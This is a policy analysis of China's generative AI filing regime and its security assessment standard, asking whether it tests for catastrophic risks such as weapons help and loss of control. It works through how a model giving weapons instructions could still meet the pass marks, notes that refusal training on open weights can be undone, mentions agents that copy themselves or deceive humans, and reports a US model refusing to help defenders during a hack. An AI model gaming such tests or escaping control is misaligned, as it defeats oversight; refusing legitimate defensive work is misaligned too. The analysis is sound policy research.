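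Besides the form and the security assessment report, the filing includes the company's user agreement and privacy policy, the rules it gave to the people who labelled its training data, a list of blocked keywords, and a set of test questions. The company also describes its algorithm, training data and content moderation system. Much of this follows the basic requirements standard, which sets the tests and pass marks.

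The guide calls for two types of test account, one with the company's added filtering and one without. Many chatbots have a separate filter that blocks forbidden questions before they reach the model, or forbidden answers before they reach the user. A tester who sees only the filtered service can't tell whether the model itself would have refused. With the unfiltered account, officials can see how the model itself responds to questions about politics, and they could do the same with questions about nerve agents if they chose to ask them. A serious evaluator of dangerous capabilities would still want much more access, possibly including the freedom to retrain the model or connect it to hacking tools.

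The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is dissatisfied, it explains what is wrong, and the company revises its documents or adjusts the model and resubmits. Once satisfied, the office sends the file to the national CAC, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical review. The company then receives a filing number if it passes, or has to start the filing again if it fails at this stage.

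The process may be less orderly in practice than the guide suggests. Bit Wise's lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices test models themselves or just forward the papers, and practices may differ between provinces. Some said that the CAC had outsourced testing to other organisations, but they couldn't identify them. They also disagreed about whether companies begin the process or wait for the CAC to ask them to. All the insiders expected the tests to focus mainly on content. Local offices have since made parts of the procedure more public. For example, Shanghai's office announced in April 2024 how it would accept filings (Mok, 2024, *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*).

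Beijing officials have given the only clear figures for how long filing takes. The city's average fell from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), which reported on a city government press conference. The officials credited one-to-one guidance for applicants. Better-prepared files would move faster, but a lighter review would produce the same drop. Beijing's office is the most experienced in the country, so companies elsewhere may wait longer.

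The reported reasons for delay date from 2024. A company can go through several rounds of retraining and retesting before the CAC is satisfied with its model's behaviour, and one lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling with the number of filings. The rules also kept changing, so a company could not rely on another company's experience from three months earlier. None of the lawyers' accounts mentions a delay because a model was too capable. This is weak evidence that capability does not cause delays, since models were less capable then and companies have little reason to publicise such a problem.

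The head of the CAC promised in August 2024 to streamline the process and cut companies' costs. According to one of the lawyers, the agency had been considering requiring the full procedure only for high-risk models. That could have moved the CAC closer to frontier oversight, depending on what it counted as high risk. App registration now spares many services the full filing, but it sorts services by whether they call a filed model.

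Under Article 19, officials can still inspect a service after its provider has filed, and the provider must explain where its training data came from, how much there is and how its algorithm works. Bit Wise also cites accounts of continuing contact between the CAC and providers after launch, similar to the agency's dealings with social media platforms.

Article 17 requires providers to update a filing when the filed information changes and to cancel it when the service ends, but does not define how large a change to a model must be before officials review it again. The 2018 rules call for a new security assessment when new technology causes "major changes" in a service's public opinion properties or its capacity for social mobilization. An upgrade that made a model much better at finding software vulnerabilities, but no more influential with the public, would not clearly meet that test.

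Published updates to filings are rare. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to only one of more than 1,100 existing filings. AI companies revise their models far more often than this. They may file major new versions as new services, the CAC may handle most changes without announcing them, or many upgrades may go through without a new review. A foreign government would need to know which of these is happening, because an assessment of last year's model provides little assurance if a stronger model now operates under the same filing number.

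### The two lighter procedures

Two other procedures are easy to confuse with the generative AI filing, partly because Chinese texts use *beian* (备案, "filing for the record") for more than one of them.

| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing | App registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Providers of recommendation and deep synthesis algorithms that could sway or mobilise the public | Providers of public generative AI services | Providers of public apps that directly call a filed model |
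| Main safety document | Self-assessment of the algorithm | Full security assessment report | No security assessment report |
| Review | Largely a formality | Provincial testing, then central review | Local review |
| Result | Entry in the online registry | Filing number | Launch number |

Under the rules on recommendation algorithms, a provider must complete an algorithm filing within ten working days after starting the service. Bit Wise infers that the drafters intended a simple record of services already running. The provider fills in an online form about itself and the algorithm, and attaches a signed commitment and a statement of how it meets its security responsibilities.

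Generative AI services often need both kinds of filing, because generating content also counts as deep synthesis. Lawyers call this the "dual filing system". A company typically completes the algorithm filing first, then the harder generative AI filing. A news report that a Chinese model has "completed its algorithm filing" may therefore refer only to the easier step, and doesn't show that officials have tested the model. A company may also file the same model twice in the algorithm registry, as Baidu did with ERNIE, once as the provider of its own app and once as technical support for business customers.

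App registration requires less than the full filing. The Guangzhou guide exempts registration applicants from the security assessment report, but most of the other materials, including the test accounts, remain on its combined list for filing and registration. Officials issue a number only after the application passes their review.

### What the public can see

Once a service is cleared, the CAC adds it to a public list. The provider must display the model's name and its filing or launch number in a prominent place or on the product's details page, so users can check whether an app runs on a filed model. This helps against unregistered copies but does not show users how the model performed in its tests.

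The older algorithm registry reveals somewhat more about how a system works. Its entries describe in general, non-technical terms the algorithm's basic principle, its purpose and where the company uses it. The CAC withholds much of what it collects to protect trade secrets. Sheehan found from screenshots in the registry's user manual that companies also list their training datasets and state whether the data include biometric or personal information. Within China, Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* ("Difficulties and improvements in the filing duty of algorithmic recommendation providers"), criticises the registry for weak disclosure and unclear limits on what companies must submit.

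The authorities do not publish the security assessment report, test questions or keyword list from a generative AI filing. Article 19 forbids participants in assessments and inspections from leaking trade secrets, state secrets or personal information. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the keyword list would help people evade it, and publishing the questions would let developers train their models to pass. European law also lets companies withhold a lot of information. But the Chinese system has no equivalent of the risk summaries that large developers must publish under SB 53, so outsiders can see that a service passed but have to trust the CAC about what the assessment involved.

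### What 1,245 filings can show

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes its totals about every two months. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had completed registration, according to its latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

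| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Filings and registrations sped up during 2026. In January and February, the CAC cleared 48 services and local offices registered 46 applications, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. In September and October, the CAC cleared 133 and local offices registered 224. Over the first ten months of the year, new registrations outnumbered new filings by 520 to 497, so registration, the lighter procedure, has become the more common way to enter the market.

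These numbers show that the system operates on a large scale and that companies take it seriously. They count services, although they are sometimes read as a count of Chinese AI models. Several services can use versions of one model. Three of the latest filings were for services on mobile phones and one was for an AI companion. The total is cumulative, so it doesn't show how many of the services still operate. It also leaves out the models that Article 2 excludes, which may include the strongest ones.

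The CAC announces only successful filings, so the totals don't show how many it refused. The technology news outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 large models and that about 45% had filed successfully. The other 55% had not necessarily failed. Bit Wise points out that research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them. A company that does not pass can adjust its model and try again, so in a sense no failure is final, though some companies may repeat the process for a long time. The published list would look much the same whether the CAC never refused a model or regularly sent dangerous ones back for repair.

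The pace of filings hints at how thorough the reviews are. Two months with a long public holiday contain roughly forty working days, so the CAC completed about three filings a day. That looks quick beside the twenty working days that the European code suggests for most evaluations. The comparison is a little unfair, because provincial offices share the testing, many reviews run at the same time, and most of the 133 services are surely nowhere near the frontier. A sensible regulator would spend little time on a phone assistant and much more on the few models that might be dangerous. The CAC may do this, but neither its rules nor its filing totals show whether it does.

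The work is also unevenly spread. Beijing alone accounted for about 30% of filed models at the start of 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). How well Chinese oversight works in practice therefore depends much on one city's office, which has presented its growing number of filings as an economic achievement and takes pride in helping companies through the process. This gives the office a reason to want each filing to succeed, though it doesn't necessarily make the office careless.

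### Registration or licence

Scholars disagree about whether the CAC's filing process works as registration or licensing. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted by Bit Wise, reports lawyers' observations that many AI firms now only register their security assessments with local CAC offices and no longer need a licence before launch. Sheehan, by contrast, wrote in February 2024 that regulators had begun treating registration "more like a licensing regime", withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

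Whether filing amounts to a licence matters a good deal for frontier safety, because a licence would let officials keep a model off the market until its developer fixes it. If filing is only notification, the state learns that a model exists and can react later.

The legal texts support Zhang's view. *Beian* systems in China record things as different as construction projects and the colour of a person's car, and Sheehan himself notes that they are explicitly not licensing systems. Article 23 of the Interim Measures deals separately with any licences that other laws require, which would be odd if the filing were itself a licence. The CAC also has a reason to avoid calling it one, because China's Administrative Licensing Law doesn't allow ministries to create licences through departmental rules, and the Interim Measures are a departmental rule. Chinese lawyers have not settled the legal nature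 of even the simpler algorithm filing. Liu would classify it as a factual administrative act, which does not itself create or remove rights.

In practice, the procedure looks much more like Sheehan's account. Officials test the model before its public release and can demand changes, and the company gets its number only when both levels are satisfied. The Guangzhou guide calls the provincial step *shenpi* (审批), the ordinary Chinese word for examination and approval. When Beijing announced the Mercedes filing, it described the model as "approved for operation" after review by several national authorities. This wording suggests that officials see the procedure as more than record-keeping.

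App stores also put pressure on companies to comply. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services, according to Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* ("A preliminary analysis of algorithm filing and security assessment requirements", 2023). The store told developers that their apps lacked licences required for operating in China, and referred to the rules on deep synthesis. A company without the right paperwork can therefore lose its users before any regulator orders it to stop. However, the removals concerned earlier rules and a different ministry's permit, so they don't prove that a generative AI filing is a licence.

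Zhang's lawyers may have seen the beginning of the lighter local track, which had cleared 955 applications by October 2026. If so, she and Sheehan were partly describing different procedures. However, her lawyers spoke of registering security assessments, and Guangzhou doesn't require such a report for an app registration. They may instead have dealt with provinces where the local office did little more than forward papers. In either case, her description fits a growing share of the apps on the Chinese market, but it does not fit well with the procedure a frontier developer would face, which is filing a new model for public use.

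For such a model, the filing works as a licence in practice, though not in law. The CAC can delay a public launch for as long as it remains dissatisfied, and it could in principle do so because a model is too good at designing weapons. However, no provision of the Interim Measures obliges it to check for that, and no public record shows that it has ever held back a model on such grounds. Because the CAC's power grew out of practice, it could also shrink without any amendment that would alert a foreign government assessing comparability. For example, the CAC could instruct its local offices to approve filings with little scrutiny without any change to Articles 2 and 17.

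## What the security assessment tests and how a model passes

The provider does most of the testing itself and reports the results when it files. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), the current basic requirements standard, sets out what the provider has to test. TC260 prepared the standard, numbered GB/T 45654-2025, with help from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other companies. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and followed TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (SAC/TC260, 2024).

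The main sample sizes and pass marks are older than either document. They appear in SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), published that October, and have hardly changed since, although models have become far more capable.

| What the provider checks | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | No sample size given | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
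| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio, video) | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords | None; weekly updates |
| Bank of test questions | 2,000 questions | None; monthly updates |
| Model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions from the bank | 90% acceptable |
| Model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions from the bank | 90% acceptable |
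| Questions the model must refuse | Bank of 500, sample of 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | Bank of 500, sample of 300 | At most 5% refused |

### Training data

A provider first checks its data sources, such as websites, data suppliers and open datasets, and must drop any source in which more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy information" (违法不良信息). The phrase covers 29 of the 31 risks on the standard's list, from inciting separatism to invading someone's privacy. The provider must also use several sources for each language and each type of data, and combine foreign data "reasonably" with Chinese data.

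The provider then filters everything it has collected and samples it. A sample of 4,000 items is enough to estimate how much of a dataset is objectionable to within about 0.6 percentage points, but it is very unlikely to catch something rare. If one document in a million explained how to make a nerve agent, the sample would have a 0.4% chance of including one. The software check covers far more data, but it looks for the listed risks. A scientific paper on how a virus spreads would probably pass because it contains no incitement, insults or defamation.

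Much of the remaining data assessment consists of checking documents. The assessor examines at least 10% of the provider's records of source checks, 10% of its open datasets for licences and 10% of its commercial data purchases for contracts. For data the provider gathered itself, the assessor looks for collection records on at least 1,000 items and checks another 100 for signs that the owner had forbidden collection. User data needs proof of permission for at least 10% of the total or 1,000 items.

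The assessor uses separate samples to check privacy. The assessor checks for consent in at least 1,000 items or 10% of the data known to contain personal information, and does the same for sensitive personal information. The assessor also searches two samples of 4,000 items, drawn from all the training data, for personal information that the provider may have missed.

People must pass an assessment before they label training examples. A second person must approve every label that the provider uses to make the model safer, and the assessor reads at least ten sets of task records to confirm that nobody reviewed their own work.

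Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data and protecting intellectual property are hard to enforce (*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*). An anonymous technology worker in Beijing has argued that companies can train on forbidden data and conceal it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, also doubts whether officials can enforce its stricter parts. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* attributes the difficulty to fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies replace their models.

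### Keywords and test questions

Providers use the keyword list to screen training data, users' questions and the model's answers. It must contain at least 200 keywords for each of eight political and public-order risks, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500 keywords, so the provider chooses most of the list and can decide whether to include the names of nerve agents.

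A user who repeatedly enters forbidden content loses access. TC260-003 set the limit at three consecutive attempts or five in a day, while the 2025 standard lets each provider set and announce its own.

The bank of 2,000 test questions must cover all 31 risks, in every language and type of content that the service offers. Each of the 17 risks in the political and discrimination groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the provider decides what the rest are about.

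To test the model, the provider draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people judge the answers. It then repeats the test using software to judge the answers. An answer is acceptable if it shows none of the 31 risks. Both tests use the model's output without the provider's added filtering, which makes them harder to pass than a test of the finished service.

Another test measures refusals using two question banks. The first contains questions the model must refuse, with at least 20 on each of the same 17 risks. The second contains questions it must answer, with at least 20 on each of 13 topics: China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, along with gender, age, occupation and health. If 300 questions are sampled from each bank, the model may wrongly answer up to 15 from the first and wrongly refuse up to 15 from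 the second. A developer therefore has to teach its model to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way, rather than make it refuse everything that mentions China's history.

### The report

TC260-003 required the provider to mark each requirement in the assessment report as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and attach evidence. A provider that missed a requirement could show that another method worked equally well, or describe its plan for meeting the requirement later. The report ended with a finding that the provider had met the requirements fully, partially or not at all. At least three responsible people had to sign an in-house report: the company's legal representative, the head of the assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legal side. One person could fill two of these roles.

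Companies could hire an outside assessor instead, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that essentially none had done so.

The 2025 standard has no such section on the report. For each requirement, it gives a method, an expected result and a verdict of "compliant" or "non-compliant", with a few optional items. It has no rule for combining the verdicts, and TC260-003 didn't say that a partial result meant rejection either. So passing depends on whether the report satisfies the officials who receive it. Of the figures in the table above, only the 5% limit and the 90% mark are in the main text of the 2025 standard. The others are in an appendix labelled "for reference".

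Providers are supposed to repeat the assessment after an "important" update to the model, but the standard doesn't define "important". The October 2023 draft would also have required them to file again with the authorities. TC260-003 dropped the refiling and required only a new in-house assessment, and the 2025 standard kept this weaker version.

### The 31 risks

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
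|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power; harming the national image; promoting terrorism, violence or pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health; defamation; invading privacy |
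| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers; answers that don't help the user |

None of the 31 entries mentions weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous behaviour. An assessor could fail a model for explaining how to make a nerve agent under the entry on endangering national security or the one on endangering someone's health. The first group also ends with a catch-all for any other content that laws and regulations prohibit, which could cover instructions for explosives or malware. But "promotion of terrorism" wouldn't obviously cover a neutral technical explanation. One company might count such an answer as a failure while another accepted it.

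The assessment is even less able to detect autonomous behaviour, because the whole list is about content. A software agent could copy itself to another server without producing any forbidden text.

The last group applies to services in fields such as critical infrastructure, automatic control, medicine and finance. It has less to do with catastrophic risk than those fields suggest, because its two entries cover wrong or useless answers and so leave out an accurate recipe for a weapon. The main text does require providers in these fields to have protections "appropriate to the level of risk", which slightly resembles the European and Californian practice of tying safeguards to danger. Under the Chinese standard, however, the level of risk depends on where the service is used, so a more capable model needs stronger protection only if it moves into a more sensitive field.

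### The clause on long-term risks

For a time, the standard mentioned the dangers missing from this list. The October 2023 draft did not include them, but four months later TC260-003 told providers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI. Providers were to be cautious about AI that might be able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify", and to focus on the possible use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

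In November 2023, between those two versions, China and 28 other parties signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) describes the declaration as focused on the risks of frontier AI. The summit may have influenced the new clause, but TC260-003 doesn't explain where the clause came from.

The assessment didn't test the clause, because TC260-003 required providers to assess themselves against chapters 5 to 8 and the clause was in chapter 4. A company could therefore report full compliance without looking for any of these dangers. On the yardstick's scale, the clause counted as written, but it wasn't binding in any way the assessment could detect.

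TC260 then removed the clause on long-term risks. The two agencies' draft *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), which TC260 published for comment on 17 May 2024, has a rewritten overview that covers cybersecurity, data security and personal information but leaves out long-term risks. The clause is also absent from the current standard, GB/T 45654-2025. Providers therefore have less to do about frontier risk under the current standard than under the document that contained the clause, at least on paper.

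The deletion doesn't show that China's leaders had lost interest. In July 2024, two months after the draft, the Communist Party's leadership called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" in a passage on public safety that also covered food, drugs and biosecurity. Sheehan concludes from this placement that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, and he is confident that they did not mean chatbot content.

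TC260 may have wanted to keep these risks for its separate safety framework, or it may have considered a duty to "pay close attention" too vague for a national standard. A provider filing today has the same duties either way. The final standard came out nine months after the Party's call, so TC260 had time to reconsider.

In August 2024, Sheehan suggested that regulators could fill the gap by making developers run technical evaluations of AI safety. Several Chinese laboratories, some with links to the state, were already working on such evaluations, and one of them, Shanghai AI Lab, had helped to draft TC260-003. The 2025 standard didn't adopt Sheehan's suggestion.

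### How a model could fail on weapons and still pass

Suppose a provider does more than the standard requires and includes 100 questions about making weapons in its bank of 2,000. It draws 1,000 questions at random, so about 50 of them concern weapons. The model answers all of these with usable instructions, and the judges mark them all as failures. If its other answers are acceptable, the model scores about 95% and passes.

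A model that has failed 50 questions could fail another 50 and still pass, because a 90% pass mark allows 100 failures in a sample of 1,000. Even if the sample happened to include all 100 weapons questions and the model failed every one, it would score exactly 90% and pass, as long as it failed no others.

This example assumes a conscientious provider. Another provider could leave weapons out of its question bank, or accept a calm and accurate answer about nerve agents because it showed none of the 31 risks. The model would then pass with no recorded failures on weapons.

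The refusal test might not catch the problem either. Suppose the provider has a bank of 500 questions and uses all 20 of its questions on terrorism and extremism to ask for help with weapons. A sample of 300 would include about 12 of them, and a model can pass while answering up to 15 questions it should have refused. A model that answered every weapons question and refused everything else would therefore pass about 95% of the time.

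A model could also pass while getting every question on any single political risk wrong, because a bank of minimum size could have just 50 questions on a risk such as separatism. But the eight political risks together need at least 400 questions, a fifth of that bank, so a model that got all of those wrong would score about 80% and fail.

An average score is a reasonable measure when each bad answer does a little harm, because fewer bad answers then mean less harm overall. It's a poor measure for weapons, since one set of working instructions might be enough to cause a disaster, however harmless the model's other answers are. To address this, the assessment would need a separate pass mark for weapons that a model had to meet regardless of its other scores.

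For example, the regulator could require at least 300 varied questions on weapons and fail any model that gave a usable answer to even one. If a model passed, the regulator could be about 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 1% of similar questions. The standard already sets a minimum number of questions for each risk, so adding a minimum score would be a small change. TC260 would also have to add weapons to the list of risks, and providers would need chemists and biologists to judge the answers.

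### What a question bank cannot measure

Even with such a rule, the test would measure how willing a model is to help, while the yardstick also covers what it can do. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often start by removing the safeguards, for example by using a version of the model that was never trained to refuse or by retraining the released version until it stops refusing. The Chinese test uses the model's raw output, which bypasses the outer filter but leaves the refusal training in place. That training offers little protection once a company publishes the model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can try to undo it. A 95% refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of what the model will do once others have downloaded it.

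An expert uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. One group might plan the production of a pathogen with the model's help while a similar group uses only the internet, and specialists would compare the plans. The comparison could reveal alarming help that judging answers one at a time would miss, since the help may come from many small corrections over several days that each look harmless.

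Testing for cyberattack and loss-of-control risks requires agent tasks. Testers give the model tools and a goal, such as breaking into a server or copying itself to another machine, and see how far it gets in an isolated computer system. The Hugging Face hack consisted of such actions, and a question bank would have revealed little about an agent's ability to carry them out.

The standard doesn't require testers to try to trick the model either. As Bit Wise points out, the tests consist of simple questions and answers, and none requires working around a refusal. Bit Wise therefore disagrees with China Media Project, which treats the bank of 2,000 questions as the Chinese form of "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke unsafe behaviour. A model could pass by refusing to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, yet still describe them to a user who claimed to be studying foreign misinformation.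 Bit Wise also notes that, in practice, commercial Chinese models resist such simple tricks and services usually close a chat after a refusal. A separate standard on machine-learning security covers resistance to deliberate attacks.

Some of the other technical requirements are useful for frontier safety. Providers must regularly check their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. After launch, they must watch for malicious inputs and attempts to steal data. They must also separate the computers used for training from those that serve users, which could make it a little harder to steal model weights. But a provider can meet all these requirements without finding out whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

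These gaps follow from the standard's purpose. According to its introduction, it is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports their filing and registration. Testing what such a service might generate for its users is sensible for that purpose, but TC260 would probably have to write a different document to test what the most capable models can do.

### The tests that officials add

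A defender of the Chinese system could reply that the standard sets only a minimum. Bit Wise calls compliance necessary but not sufficient, because officials test the model themselves before it can launch. Provincial offices often demand better results than the standard does, according to NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services. It advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%.

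A stricter pass mark can change the result. At 97%, a model can answer at most 9 of the 300 questions it should refuse and still pass. The model in the example above, which answered about 12 questions on weapons, would then fail nearly nine times out of ten, but only if the provider had chosen to ask about weapons.

The Wall Street Journal reported even larger numbers in July 2024, in an article quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. People familiar with the process told the newspaper that the CAC required companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions. Companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, about half of which concerned political ideology and criticism of the Party. The article doesn't describe the other half, which could include questions about weapons.

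The known parts of the officials' own tests also concern politics. Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that CAC officials would test models' answers on political topics and President Xi Jinping. One company told the newspaper that its model had failed the first round for unclear reasons, and that it had to guess what to change before the model passed. A developer whose model had failed for being dangerous would need a clearer explanation to fix the problem reliably.

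All these accounts date from 2024 or rely on interviews from that year, and the officials may have since added questions about weapons or cyberattacks. No public evidence shows that they have, so a foreign government would have to mark this part of the table "not shown". The CAC could supply much of the missing evidence without revealing its questions by publishing the topics its officials test and how many models failed on each.

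## Separating political content control from catastrophic-risk safety

Outsiders can't tell whether the CAC's own tests cover weapons, but a foreign government can sort the published requirements by purpose. It can't accept or dismiss them as a block. Article 4 of the Interim Measures, for example, bans incitement to subversion and advocacy of terrorism in the same sentence. The legal scholars Mimi Zou and Lu Zhang write that the Measures address various risks, particularly those of information content. A fair number of the remaining requirements have a less obvious purpose.

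### Three questions for each requirement

A judge can ask the same questions about every requirement:

- What harm does the text name?
- Would a politically silent but dangerous model satisfy it?
- Could officials point the same machinery at dangerous capabilities without new law?

A requirement's wording is only a first guide to its purpose, because some requirements mention no harm and others mention one so broad, such as harm to national security, that it could cover almost anything.

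A hypothetical model could discuss China's political system and history exactly as a censor would like, and also give expert help to anyone who wants to make a nerve agent or break into a power grid. Any requirement that this model satisfies offers no protection against catastrophe at present. The model could not simply be silent on politics, because the basic requirements standard tests whether models will answer questions about these subjects.

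"New law" here means a new statute or departmental rule. Without either, officials can revise a recommended standard, add questions to their own tests or tell inspectors to look for something different. They could make or undo such changes quickly and without public notice.

A requirement is relevant to catastrophic risk if the imaginary model would breach it, or if officials could usefully redirect it toward that risk under existing rules. Otherwise, it counts as either political or a general protection for consumers and personal data, depending on the harm named in its text. Relevance is a low bar, and a tool that officials could redirect earns none of the yardstick's four grades until they redirect it.

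### Eight requirements sorted

The article numbers below refer to AGORA's English text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Requirement | Harm the text names | Would the dangerous model satisfy it? | Could officials redirect it without new law? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values (Article 4) | Subversion, separatism, damage to the national image, terrorism, obscenity, false information | Mostly | No | Political only |
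| Refusal tests (basic requirements standard) | Political offences and discrimination | Yes | Yes, by adding questions on weapons | Relevant to catastrophic risk |
| Data source checks (Article 7 and the standard) | Infringement of intellectual property, misuse of personal data, poor data | Yes | Only weakly | General consumer or data protection |
| Labelling (Article 12 and the labelling rules) | Deception about what is real | Yes | No | General consumer or data protection |
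| Confidentiality of users' inputs (Article 11) | Invasion of privacy | Yes | No | General consumer or data protection |
| User identification (deep synthesis rules) | None directly | Yes | Yes, by restricting dangerous functions to vetted users | Relevant to catastrophic risk |
| Incident handling (Article 14) | Illegal content and illegal use | Only until the provider discovers the misuse | It already covers crimes by users | Relevant to catastrophic risk |
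| Cooperation with inspection (Article 19) | None | Yes, until officials ask the right questions | Yes | Relevant to catastrophic risk |

Data source checks are the hardest row to classify. Article 7 requires lawful sources, respect for intellectual property, consent for personal information, and efforts to improve the data's accuracy and diversity. It doesn't mention politics. But the standard adds a filter for illegal content, with political offences at the top of the list, so a stricter judge might move this row to "political only". Officials could also tell providers to remove papers on dangerous pathogens, which might weaken a model's knowledge of weapons. However, the standard's sampling would miss a rare document, and a model with internet access could look the paper up.

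Labelling began with the deep synthesis rules, which, as Sheehan notes, protect both people's "likeness rights" and the "nation's image". Its main use today is against fraud and impersonation. The law professor Zou Xuegeng (2026) explains in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* ("Protecting the healthy development of AI through cybersecurity law") that labels help to trace where synthetic content came from, although the tools for removing them keep improving. He connects them with a September 2026 opinion of the Supreme People's Court, under which anyone who makes and uses a recognisable digital likeness of a person without consent infringes that person's rights. These measures protect individuals, but labelling AI-generated instructions for making a nerve agent does not stop anyone from using them.

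Article 9 of the Interim Measures refers only to agreements with registered users. The duty to check real identities comes from the deep synthesis rules, which require providers to verify users, for instance by phone number, before letting them publish. A provider that knows its users could reserve detailed help with virology for vetted laboratories, and the police could trace someone who had asked for help with an attack. Identity checks work only on hosted services, because people who run downloaded weights on their own computers don't have to identify themselves to the developer.

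Article 14 is the only requirement in the table that already applies to dangerous misuse as written. When a provider discovers that a user is breaking the law with its service, it must take measures ranging from a warning to cutting off access, keep the records, and report to the authorities. Making a nerve agent is a crime, so the duty applies. But the article covers users, so it doesn't apply to a software agent that acts against its operator's wishes. It also sets no deadline in days and depends on the provider noticing the violation.

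The inspection duty may be the most useful provision for catastrophic-risk safety. Providers must explain their training data and algorithms to officials and give them "necessary technical, data, and other supports and assistance". An inspector could cite this wording to request a version of the model without refusal training, which serious testing of dangerous capabilities often requires. The company might dispute whether this was "necessary". The duty also covers only services offered to the public.

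Only one row is political only, which seems low for a regime that grew out of censorship, but the rows are not equally important. Article 4 provides most of the material for the refusal tests and the data filter, and probably for much of what officials test themselves. CSET's introduction to its translation of the 2024 SAC/TC260 document sorts the risks similarly. It describes bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as concerns that other countries share, and guidelines for answering questions about Chinese politics and history as specific to China's censored internet. None of these examples concerns catastrophic risk.

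### Weapons instructions as "illegal content"

A defender of the regime could reasonably argue that it already forbids weapons instructions, because they are illegal content. Chinese criminal law punishes people who teach others how to commit crimes or publish instructions online for making guns and other prohibited items. Article 4 of the generative AI rules bans content that the law prohibits. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model, for example by retraining, and report to the authorities. If a chatbot gave a user a recipe for a nerve agent, its provider would at least have to act once it discovered this.

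A request can be dangerous without being illegal. Someone building a weapon may mostly need answers that are each lawful on their own, such as why a cell culture keeps dying or where to buy a certain pump.

A harmless request can also look criminal. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Kristy Loke writes that after the Hugging Face hack, an American model refused to help with the defence, and the defenders turned to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. It was useful here that GLM-5.2 accepted their requests, but an attacker could have made similar ones. A developer who checks only whether the output is illegal will have trouble telling a defender from an attacker.

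The remedy in Article 14 also works poorly for open-weight models, because a developer can't retrain copies that people have already downloaded.

The duty to suppress weapons instructions could therefore count as a limited safeguard against misuse, but it doesn't evaluate a model's capabilities or address loss of control. It would deserve more credit if the CAC stated publicly that it interprets "illegal content" to include such instructions.

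### Two meanings of state security

Chinese rules also cite state or national security, which can mean the survival of Party rule or the protection of the country from attack. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, combined the two in an essay on the risks of AI that Caixin reprinted on 13 September 2026. The essay came out in the CAC's magazine, so the officials who review filings are among its likely readers. A Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), called it one of the clearest accounts of how China assesses the dangers. American AI companies were calling for slower development at the time. Chen didn't mention their calls, and Beijing dismissed them, as Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*.

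The financial news site JRJ published Chen's list of AI risks in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* ("China's minister of state security: AI development brings six major risks", 2026). Political security comes first. Chen writes that "hostile forces" use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and wage "cognitive warfare". He then lists cyberattack, espionage, foreign monopolies on technology, disruption of social governance, and changes in warfare.

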